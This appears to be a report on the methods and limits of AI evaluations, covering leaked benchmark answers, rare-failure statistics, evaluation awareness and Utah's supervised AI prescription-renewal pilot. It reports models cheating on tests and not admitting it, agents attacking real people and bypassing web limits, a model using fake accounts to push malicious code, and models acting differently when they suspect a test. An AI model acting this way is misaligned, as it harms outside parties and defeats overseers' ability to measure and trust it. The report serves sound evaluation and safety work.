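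A determined attacker would probably have got more from the same models. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may also have known too little biology to recognise wrong advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A novice working alone could realistically face these problems, but a well-organised group could overcome some of them.

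Today's models are also far stronger. GPT-5 came out with about two weeks of the trial left, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Outside evaluators sometimes have less than a week to test a model before its release, so developers can't use a trial like this to decide whether to release a particular model. Its best use may be to check how well quicker tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

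One quicker method is to estimate the comparison group's result. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders guessed how long the work would have taken without the model. Hong and colleagues' trial gives a reason to distrust such guesses. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of people with the internet alone and 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both figures and the difference between them.

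Evaluators also have to decide which tools the comparison group can use. A comparison with people who have internet access but no AI measures what AI as a whole contributes, although a criminal could already use last year's models. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may therefore want a third group with an older one. But if each new model added only a little to the one before, every release could look harmless in these comparisons while the total uplift became large. Evaluators still need the group without AI to measure that total.

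### Models that find the answers

Many tests reuse problems that people have already solved, and the solutions are often online. In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, searched its old test records for cases in which a model had used such solutions. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test is meant to measure and how the test works. The definition depends on whether the result is valid, not on the model's intent, so it also covers honest misunderstandings.

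CAISI used AI reviewers to search the records, and people then checked every apparent success. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task with an answer or walkthrough from the web, and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, o3 twice read a later version of the code that already contained the fix.

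Such cases made up 0.3% of the Cybench records and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified records. These are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some. They are also averages over many models, most of which never succeeded this way. If GPT-5 had attempted each Cybench task three times, its three cases would have been 2.5% of its runs, enough to affect a comparison with a similar model.

Cutting off the internet would not have blocked every leaked answer, because CAISI had accidentally left one Cybench solution in a configuration file, where models found it.

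### How much of the gain from search is real?

Leaks can be far more common in tests of knowledge. Wang and colleagues ran six medical benchmarks, with and without search, on Tongyi Deep Research, an AI agent from Alibaba that searches the web and reads pages before answering. They used another model to detect pages that gave away the answer. The last column here comes from their counts.

| Benchmark | Score without search | Score with search | Questions where the agent found the answer |
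|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72% | 87% | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92% | 95% | 8% |
| Medbullets | 73% | 76% | 3% |
| MedQA | 89% | 91% | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 15% | 25% | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 28% | 41% | 1% |

On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points. The agent found leaked answers to only about 1% of the questions, so leaks of that kind can explain at most about one point of the gain. If an evaluator switched off search to prevent them, most of the drop in the score would come from losing real ability.

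MedMCQA is harder to interpret. The agent got 98% of the questions right when it found the answer. It got 84% right when its search results included pages linked to the benchmark but it found neither the question nor the answer. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaks added about 13 points on a quarter of the questions, or 3 points overall, which would be a fifth of the 15-point gain from search.

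Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the difference between the agent's score of 24.8% on the full exam and its score of 20.8% on questions where no benchmark-related pages appeared in the search results. But the two scores come from different sets of questions, which may differ in difficulty. The same subtraction for MedMCQA gives −3 points, even though leaked answers can hardly have lowered the score. A better method would be to run the same questions twice, once with the leaked pages blocked.

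Leakage also depends on the agent, so a benchmark that is fairly safe with one may be useless with another. Tongyi found the answers to 3% of the MedQA questions, whereas Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 it was asked.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a leaked answer usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is. That is a less serious error than false reassurance, but it can lead a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily. If the real target has a known flaw and someone has published a working attack, a competent attacker would look for it, so a model that finds it online hasn't exposed a fault in the test. Evaluators should rule out only the help that exists because the task is an old competition or a public benchmark.

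### Correcting the score

Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 40 runs, each on a different task, and a reviewer finds that it looked up the answer in three of them. The evaluator could report:

- 25%, by counting all ten successes
- 17.5%, by counting the three runs as failures
- 19%, by discarding the three runs and counting seven successes out of 37

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends discarding such runs when they are rare, and having an AI judge mark them as failures when they are common. Marking them as failures makes sense if the aim is to remove any reward for breaking the rules. But the model might have solved those three tasks without the leaked answers, so a safety evaluator can conclude only that its real success rate is between 17.5% and 25%. Repeating the three tasks with the answers out of reach would narrow that range.

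CAISI also found faults in its own instructions. It had not told models that they were not allowed to look up Cybench solutions. On another test, it had forbidden them to look up any further information about a flaw, although human researchers would normally download the software's source code and inspect it. It has since rewritten the rules to let models do this.

Clear rules make comparisons between models fairer, but they can't replace technical limits. If one model obeys a ban on looking up solutions and another ignores it, the difference in their scores partly reflects obedience. An overly broad ban is also risky in a safety evaluation, because an obedient model would avoid methods that an attacker would tell it to use.

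Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In tests described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not reliably admit to attempts at cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It knows of no cheating that has inflated its reported results, but it can't guarantee that none has. It adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

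### Tests that reached real people

An agent's action on someone else's website may be irreversible, unlike a false score, which can be corrected later. AISI used to run its hacking tests with open internet access, to match what an attacker would have. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of a single task. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

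Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5, which attempted the task 43 times. By these counts, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of its runs, and the other models together did so in one run out of 79.

AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet. In four other incidents, an outside partner's tests gave Claude internet access by accident. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and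 found no further cases as serious as these.

Less serious problems also occurred in ordinary work on the web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, reached restricted data, or got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

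Running the tests offline is a sensible precaution. The volunteers in the laboratory trial had consented and an ethics board had approved the study, but nobody had asked the owners of these websites. But it also makes the tests less realistic. People outside Anthropic can still connect a model to the web, so a low offline score no longer shows what they could do with it.

AISI's response was more limited. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most of its evaluation work could resume. It has reassessed the design of its tests, and it now controls internet access more tightly and monitors runs as they happen.

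### What each remedy gives up

Evaluators can restrict what a model can reach, or watch what it does and correct the result. The main options differ in which problem they solve:

| Remedy | Leaked answers | Side effects | Realism given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied set of documents, no internet | Evaluators can check the whole set | Prevents them if the isolation works | Searching for sources and judging them |
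| Frozen copy of part of the web | Evaluators can delete known answer pages | Prevents them if the isolation works | New pages, and sites that respond to what the user does |
| Live web with answer pages blocked | Misses copies that nobody has listed | Does not prevent them | Very little |
| Live web with transcript review | Finds many of them afterwards | Finds them too late | None |

A supplied set of documents makes conditions equal, as the engineers' handbook does. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, it can make a model look more or less capable than it is. If the evaluator supplies exactly the right documents, the model doesn't have to find them. If an important document is missing, the model may fail at something it could do with an ordinary search.

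A frozen copy of the web preserves more of the work of searching, because the model still has to choose what to look for and ignore poor sources. Any form it submits never reaches a real website. Evaluators can also give next year's model the same pages, which makes the scores easier to compare. But the copy will be a year older by then, while an attacker will have the current web. It is also a poor substitute for the live web when a task requires an account, a software download or a reply from another person.

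Blocking answer pages on the live web is the least restrictive technical measure, but it is hard to do thoroughly. Wang and colleagues point out that medical exam questions circulate on revision sites and forums as well as on the sites that host benchmarks. New or private questions avoid much of this problem without restricting the web, but outsiders can't check questions they haven't seen.

The main advantage of transcript review is that it leaves the test unchanged, but it misses some leaks. Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the answer leaks that people had identified on Medbullets. CAISI got better results by giving its AI reviewers the intended solution and combining the verdicts of several reviewers. However accurate the review is, it can't undo side effects, such as a form that a model has already sent.

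Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live monitoring classifier the company has built to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluators then have to decide how to score the interrupted run. Counting it as a failure could give false reassurance, because the model may have been about to succeed by legitimate means.

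Another compromise would be to let a model read live pages but block it from submitting anything, just as participants in the laboratory trial could read online forums but not post on them. This would prevent many side effects but not all, because opening a link is enough to trigger an action on some websites. It would also not stop the model from finding leaked answers.

How much internet access to allow depends on the task. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline. This makes them only slightly less realistic, because models had mostly used the internet to install software, which evaluators can install beforehand. For hacking tests, CAISI allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites, since models also had good reasons to consult technical documentation. It accepts that full internet access may sometimes be the most realistic way to measure a model's maximum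 capability.

For tests of dangerous knowledge, a frozen copy of the web with private questions seems the best default, provided that evaluators check why the model failed. Suppose a model completes 42 of 100 tasks with such a copy, and the transcripts show that in eight of its failures it tried to open a relevant page that the copy didn't contain. If nothing else changed, its score on the live web could be anywhere from 42% to 50%. A developer whose threshold is 50% should add the missing pages and rerun those eight tasks before concluding that the model falls short.

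## Alignment tests: how many runs it takes to find a rare failure

When AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026, most of the runs were uneventful. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 kept to its task in 34 of 43 runs, so its average score for good behaviour would have been 79%, and its best run would have scored 100%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, which neither score would reveal.

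When a single serious failure matters, an evaluator needs to know how often runs contain one. If p is the chance that a run contains a serious failure, the chance that all k runs are safe is (1 − p)^k, and the pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even with an average safety score of 99%, a model that a company runs 100 times a day would fail at least once on nearly two days out of three.

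Rare failures can easily escape a test. This is the chance of seeing at least one:

| Failure rate | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |

A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

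### What a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator sees no failures in 300 runs. A model with a failure rate of 1% would produce this result about 5% of the time, and a model with a higher rate would produce it less often. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. In general, when no run fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

A failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures in a million uses. That is the highest number consistent with the result, not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. An evaluator needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to lower that limit to ten in a million.

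The bound also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If the reviewers miss half of them, 300 apparently clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of 2%.

The runs have to be independent, and the test cases have to resemble the situations in which people will use the model. If a model always fails in one situation out of 1,000 and nowhere else, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen situations has a 63% chance of including a bad one, while a test that runs one randomly chosen situation 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance. If the failure is equally likely in every situation, both designs are equally likely to find it, so an evaluator who doesn't know how the failures are distributed should spread the runs across many situations.

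Real failures seem to cluster. The four serious break-ins that Anthropic found among about 481 million transcripts all happened in tests from the same outside partner. Most of the transcripts showed no sign that the model had internet access, so the overall rate of about 1 break-in per 120 million transcripts is not meaningful.

### Forecasting from near misses

Few evaluators can run a test hundreds of thousands of times, so researchers have tried to predict rare failures from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, uses the fact that some safe answers come closer to failure than others. For each query, it estimates an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test would probably record two queries as equally safe even if their probabilities were 1 in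 10,000 and 1 in a billion.

Most of the risk comes from the worst queries, and a model in wide use receives far more queries than any test contains. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a sample. They assume that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries reaches.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst query in 10,000 should then produce the behaviour about once in 460 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

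In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to get two 2024 Claude models and their base versions (the same models before assistant training) to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

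The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. That difference matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

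A second experiment is closer to an alignment test. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast its highest probability of choosing the bad option, with an average error of 5 percentage points. When no prompt in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, the average error was 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18. Evaluators most need forecasts in that situation. Choosing an option in an artificial question also differs from taking the action it describes.

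The method works best for short answers, because an evaluator can calculate the probability of a given sentence from the model's word probabilities. For an agent that works for hours, the evaluator would have to repeat the whole run many times for every test case. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only for samples up to 1,000 times larger than the original, with the same kind of queries, whereas attackers change their queries when the first ones don't work.

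### Forecasting from a few failures

In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) start from attempts that have already succeeded and predict pass@k for as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. "Success" can mean solving a maths problem or getting a model to comply with a harmful request, so the same method can forecast an ability or a safety failure.

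The usual approach has been to plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes, draw a straight line through the points and extend it, which can give values above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and that some are much noisier than others.

Their alternative is to estimate how success rates vary between problems. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best explains the successes and failures on each problem. One such curve has an average success rate of 1% and gives

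pass@k = k / (k + 99)

At 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 91%. If every problem had a success rate of exactly 1%, it would be over 99.9%. The difference comes from problems with success rates near zero, which determine the result when there are many attempts. The method therefore directs more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes.

Kazdan and colleagues tested this on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Using at most 10,000 attempts in total, which is no more than about 100 per problem, their estimates were closer to the true results than those from older methods. For some models the mean squared error was more than ten times lower, so the typical error was about a third as large. They could show a clear benefit from directing attempts to hard problems only on synthetic data,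 so it is uncertain how much this contributed to the improvement.

The method of Kazdan and colleagues has a serious gap for alignment tests. If every run is safe, the best-fitting curve puts all the failure rates at practically zero and forecasts that the model will never fail. The simple bound of 3 divided by the number of runs better reflects the remaining uncertainty. The method becomes useful once a few failures have appeared. Before then, an evaluator has to measure near misses or settle for the bound.

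### The same model in a different test

Even a very large number of runs describes only the set-up that the evaluator tested. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 answers from six leading models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds:

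- ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which several agents work on the answer
- map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate workers and combines what comes back

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the margin Gringras had chosen in advance to treat as no real difference. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in 14.

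The main suspected cause is that map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question. The workers then answered an open question, and a final step turned their replies back into a choice. In a separate experiment, three workers each saw the whole question, and 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers were safe, the same number as without the workers.

Gringras also compared open answers with multiple choice on the same items. Open answers scored 4.8 points safer on bias and 19.6 points safer on sycophancy. But an AI judge graded the open answers while a program read off the multiple-choice ones, so the model may have been equally safe in both formats. The gap also can't explain why scores fell under map-reduce, because open answers scored safer. Perhaps the scores fall when the scaffold converts the open answers back to multiple choice.

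Some models showed much larger effects than the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 score 18.8 points higher. A developer who relied on the average could wrongly conclude that the scaffold hardly affected its own model. Gringras argues for testing each configuration separately and against basing a release decision on a single combined safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anything from useless to very reliable.

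One weakness of the study is that Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested, although the map-reduce result holds when Opus 4.6 is excluded. The benchmarks also measure fairly common faults, so they don't show how a scaffold affects a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

### Harmless because incapable

A model can also get a good safety score because it can't do the tasks. For example, an agent that can't install software packages will never install a malicious one. If a model can do only half of the tasks in a test, and causes harm on 40% of those, it will look safe on 80% of the whole test.

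*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each of 212 risky coding tasks a harmless twin. In one pair, the risky task asks the agent to merge new code that has failed a required check, while in the twin the check passes. Programs inspect files, databases and server records for evidence of harm, so a leaked password counts as harm even if the agent's account of its work looks innocent.

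Each agent attempts the risky task four times and its twin four times. The risky task counts towards the safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four runs. If it counts, the agent fails it if even one of the four risky runs is harmful. Feng and colleagues applied these rules to 51 combinations of 11 models and five scaffolds, for a total of 86,496 runs.

| Model and scaffold | Twins completed in all four runs | Eligible tasks with harm in at least one run |
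|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 92.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Codex | 97.2% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 97.2% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5.3, Mini-SWE-agent | 96.2% | 28.4% |
| GLM-5.3, Codex | 96.2% | 77.0% |

Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally competent with the same scaffold, but one caused harm on far more tasks than the other. GLM-5.3 was equally competent with both scaffolds in the table, but the share of tasks on which it caused harm differed by 49 percentage points. These differences are much larger than the average scaffold effects Gringras found, perhaps because these agents could act, not only answer questions.

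Counting the worst of four runs also makes a big difference to the reported rate of harm. For Opus 4.8, the 20.9% could mean harm in as few as 5.2% of individual runs, if each failed task went wrong only once. In one example, the model Kimi-K3 was working in Codex when a user asked it to open internal files to anyone with a link. It recognised the danger and considered pausing, but decided that its instructions to work autonomously ruled that out, and published the files. In another run of the same task, it decided that those instructions didn't override safety and stopped, so an evaluator who ran the task only once could have missed the failure.

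Four runs are still far too few to find rare failures reliably. If a model does harm on a task in 1% of runs, four runs of that task will reveal the harm about 4% of the time.

The rule for twins is also stricter than it needs to be. An agent that completes a twin 90% of the time has only a 66% chance of completing it four times in a row. If it fails once, the task drops out of the safety score, even if the agent caused verified harm on the risky version. A safer rule would report every verified harm and use the twins only to interpret clean results. Feng and colleagues add that an agent may fail a twin because it refuses a harmless request, which their checks can't distinguish from inability. They also ran Codex and Claude Code without the usual permission checks, so the figures don't show how often harm would occur with those safeguards on.

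### Tests that the model recognises

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, undermines that assumption. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

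A model may consider the possibility without acting on it. In the worst case, though, it behaves perfectly whenever the thought occurs to it, and only about 12 of 300 clean runs are evidence about ordinary use. Twelve clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, compared with 1% for 300.

Running 25 times as many tests would bring the number of runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test back to 300, but those runs are unlikely to be typical, because the scenarios that tempt a model most strongly often look the most artificial. According to the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and rated its agreement with the claim that the model cannot hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain". If a model recognises every test, extra runs only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it knows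 it is being tested.

Human candidates also always know they are taking an exam, but that does little harm to a test of ability. A lawyer can pass an ethics exam and steal from a client a year later, so boards also rely on supervisors who have seen the candidate at work, and on disciplinary action afterwards. Alignment evaluators want a test to reveal what boards learn from watching people work, which is one reason to observe models during real use too.

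Much less is known about how much this awareness changes a model's behaviour than about how often it occurs. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and had an AI judge score the results. In 43% of audit transcripts, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic says little about which way those choices changed or by how much.

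Other evidence is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do. These findings can both be true if the recognition that affects behavior often goes unstated, in which case counting such statements would be a poor way to measure the problem.

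Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage. A clean record from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence.

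Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, offer a way to measure how easily models identify a benchmark as a test, so that evaluators can replace the obvious ones. Evaluators can also change the model's internal activity during the test. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write a certain kind of code annotation mainly when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved in tests as it would in use. They derived the adjustment from the original model, before it had learned the habit. This is encouraging because an evaluator wouldn't know in advance what a model does differently in tests.

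This kind of steering requires access to the model's internals, which many outside evaluators lack. A harmless coding habit is also an easy case, and steering might cause failures that the unmodified model would never produce. Even so, an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 ordinary runs and six in 300 steered runs shouldn't report an upper bound of 1%. Until someone shows that the steering caused those six failures, 2% is the safer working estimate.

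## Graded supervision: medical residency and an AI that renews prescriptions

A doctor can pass every exam and still freeze when a patient collapses, so hospitals supervise new doctors before letting them practice alone. In the United States this stage of training, called residency, usually lasts three to seven years, with less supervision as the resident improves. Utah has adopted a similar plan for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Physicians check every decision at first and only a sample later.

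### Independence, one task at a time

Engineering boards mostly count years of experience. Medical educators increasingly judge each kind of work separately, using what the Dutch researcher Olle ten Cate called entrustable professional activities in 2005. Each activity is a complete piece of work that a supervisor can hand over, such as treating a patient with appendicitis. The American Board of Surgery defines 18 of them for general surgery. For each activity, a resident moves through five levels:

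| Level | What the resident may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observe |
| 2 | Do the work with a supervisor in the room |
| 3 | Do the work with a supervisor close enough to come quickly |
| 4 | Do the work unsupervised |
| 5 | Supervise others |

The same resident can be at level 4 for repairing a hernia and at level 2 for removing part of the bowel. A hospital can therefore let a resident do one procedure independently before they are ready to do others that way.

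The supervisor on duty decides how closely to watch a resident each night, but lasting decisions depend on more people. The body that accredits US residencies requires each programme to have a committee of at least three faculty members that reviews every resident at least twice a year and advises the programme's director. The committee can consider procedures that supervisors watched, patient records, colleagues' reports, and discussions in which a supervisor asks what the resident would have done if the case had gone differently.

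Kennedy and colleagues found in 2008 that, besides skill, supervisors consider whether trainees know their limits, work conscientiously and tell the truth. A less skilled resident who calls for help in time may be safer to leave unsupervised than a more skilled one who hides mistakes.

### How reliable are the supervisors?

Individual supervisors miss much of what residents do well or badly. In a 1992 study, Noel and colleagues showed 203 faculty physicians recordings of residents with scripted strengths and weaknesses. Physicians who wrote free-form assessments noticed about a third of these strengths and weaknesses. Those who used a structured form noticed about twice as many, but the physicians still disagreed about whether the residents were competent.

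Asking supervisors a better question also improves their assessments. Weller and colleagues (2014), in *Can I leave the theatre?*, analysed 338 assessments of trainee anaesthetists. Supervisors' scores were much more reliable when they rated how closely they needed to supervise the trainee than when they used a conventional scale. The new ratings were also less lenient and identified some trainees who were performing below expectations. This makes sense, because anaesthetists decide every day whether they can leave the room, so they have more practice at that judgement than at giving numerical scores.

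Some supervisors recognise a weak trainee and pass them anyway. For *Failure to Fail*, Dudek, Marks and Regehr (2005) interviewed 21 supervisors, who blamed missing documentation, uncertainty about what to document, the prospect of an appeal and a lack of good options for remedial training. Using several supervisors reduces the risk of a false pass, unless none of them will report a weak trainee. If each of ten supervisors has an independent 30% chance of reporting a serious weakness, there is a 97% chance that at least one will.

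### What Utah allowed

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that interviews patients online and decides whether to renew a prescription. State law reserves that decision for licensed professionals, but Utah can suspend such rules for a limited trial. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once by up to 12 more. The service opened in January 2026.

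The system may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If anything raises a concern, it must pass the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

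Physician review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the agreement applies that review to the first 250 patients across all drugs combined. For phase 2, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case.

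To move between phases, Doctronic must report how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), says only that the system must show "consistent safety" before phase 2.

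Utah was more specific with a second company, Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first stage 13% of the time and would almost never pass the second. But a system with a true rate of 99% would fail the second stage 54% of the time, so the rule prevents false passes by allowing many false fails.

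### Reports and liability

Every month, Doctronic must report how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what complaints it received, along with a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. It may not learn of every case, because a patient who has a bleed may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic.

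The agreement protects Doctronic from enforcement by the state's licensing division, as well as any physician who is listed as the prescriber but has no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. However, Doctronic declared in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

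Michelle Mello, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said the courts had not yet settled who would be liable in a lawsuit over the AI, mostly because the question had not come before them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

### The first results

The figures for the first five months, as Fierce Healthcare reports them, come from Doctronic's own physicians. Out of every 1,000 requests, they imply roughly this:

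- The AI recommended 720 renewals. The first physician agreed with 655 and asked for more information about 65.
- A second physician found 43 of those 65 acceptable, which left 22 that neither had approved.
- The AI escalated the other 280. Physicians considered 87 of those escalations overly cautious.

The agreement rate is 91% counting only the first physician. It rises to 97% with the second, but this resembles a retake that only failing candidates may sit. No second physician reviewed the 655 approved renewals, and one might have objected to some of them. The objections also weren't purely random. If physicians objected to 9% of cases at random, a second one would have upheld about six of the 65 objections, but 22 were upheld.

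The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is fairer than an agreement rate alone, since physicians also differ. But the physicians and the AI could all agree and still be wrong. The reviewers judged the information that the AI had gathered, so if it never asked about dizziness, they might all approve a blood pressure drug that was making the patient faint.

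About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

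The pilot was still in phase 1 around August. By then the state had started an independent evaluation, which matters because a company's physicians may be as reluctant to fail its product as supervisors are to fail a resident. Medical Economics puts the price of a renewal at $4. That doesn't pay for much of a physician's time, so Doctronic has a strong reason to want the later phases.

### What the doctors objected to

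On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had heard of it only after it went live. They argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. The state refused the next day because a physician was still approving every renewal. This reason answers the medical objection for phase 1 but not for the later phases.

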